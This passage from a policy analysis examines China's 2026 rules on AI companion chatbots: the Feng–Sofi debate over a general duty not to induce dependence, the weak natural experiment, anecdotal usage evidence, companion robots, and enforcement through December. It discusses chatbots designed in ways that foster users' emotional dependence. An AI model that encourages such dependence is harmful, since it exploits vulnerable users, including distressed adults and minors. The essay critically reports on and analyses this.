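Feng's case builds on Sofi's essay of January. Both writers trace dependence to the way companies design chatbots, and neither wants the United States to copy China's system. But Sofi picked out three specific mechanisms and rejected the continuous assessment of users' emotions. Feng wants the general duty not to induce dependence, which covers attachments that form slowly and that a two-hour reminder misses. But someone then has to decide who is dependent. Feng admits that the same habit can be harmless comfort for one person and dependency for another, and she does not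 explain how a regulator would tell them apart without the monitoring that Sofi wanted to avoid.

### A poor natural experiment

Sofi had expected China's experience to help show whether his three mechanisms work. Such a natural experiment needs a change that affects some people and not others, and a way to measure both groups, but China provided little of either.

The final measures weakened or dropped all three mechanisms, so the versions Sofi admired were not tested in July. The two-hour reminder also started everywhere on the same day as identity checks, limits on minors and the closure of the largest persona services. If people now spend less time with companions, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

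The age limits offer a better chance, because researchers could compare people just under 18, who may not have a virtual partner, with people just over 18, who may. Users like Zhou Qi would make the comparison less reliable, because three records list her as an adult. The companies hold the necessary data and must report some of it to provincial offices, but nothing requires anyone to publish it.

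Evidence on use and dependence since July is therefore mostly anecdotal. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (5 November 2026) describes a 27-year-old office worker who became anxious whenever she couldn't reach her chatbot and went back to counselling. It also quotes a doctoral student who is happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI. Its survey and usage figures date from before the measures took effect. In mid-November, Guangming Daily was still warning readers about AI companionship becoming an emotional necessity, which suggests that the state press did not consider the problem solved.

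Demand may also be moving to other products. On 30 June, the day Yuanbao's personas disappeared, the robot maker UBTECH presented lifelike companion robots priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. The company told Southern Metropolis Daily that the robots were for adults and offered companionship, not an intimate relationship.

No published figures appear to show how often companies detected a suicidal user, what help they gave, how many emergency contacts they called or what happened afterwards. Zhang Linghan considers the vague threshold for intervention the hardest part of the new rules, because companies have no quantitative standard for deciding when a user's emotions require it. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that having pop-ups and a mode for minors does not prove that a platform has done its duty. It also matters whether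 the product encourages dependence, and whether the company acts when it finds a risk.

### Enforcement by December

The official enforcement figures come from the wider AI campaign and cover a period before the companion measures took effect. The CAC reported on 6 July that the campaign's first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and personas, and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. Shanghai's 14,000 personas are a separate count. The first phase's targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material.

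On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily says its targets include AI software that creates unsuitable personas and produces suggestive or vulgar content. In a later phase, officials were to check whether children could leave minor mode without verification and whether the mode contained addictive features such as tipping. Those checks bear directly on the new rules, but the campaign covered much besides AI, including pornographic comics and the exposure of children's private information.

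News coverage from September to early December appears to include no reports of penalties under the companion measures themselves. This is weak evidence that there were none, since a provincial office can summon a company's managers or order corrections without announcing it. The actions regulators publicised mostly concerned sexual content, children and missing paperwork, and no company is known to have been punished for making an adult emotionally dependent.
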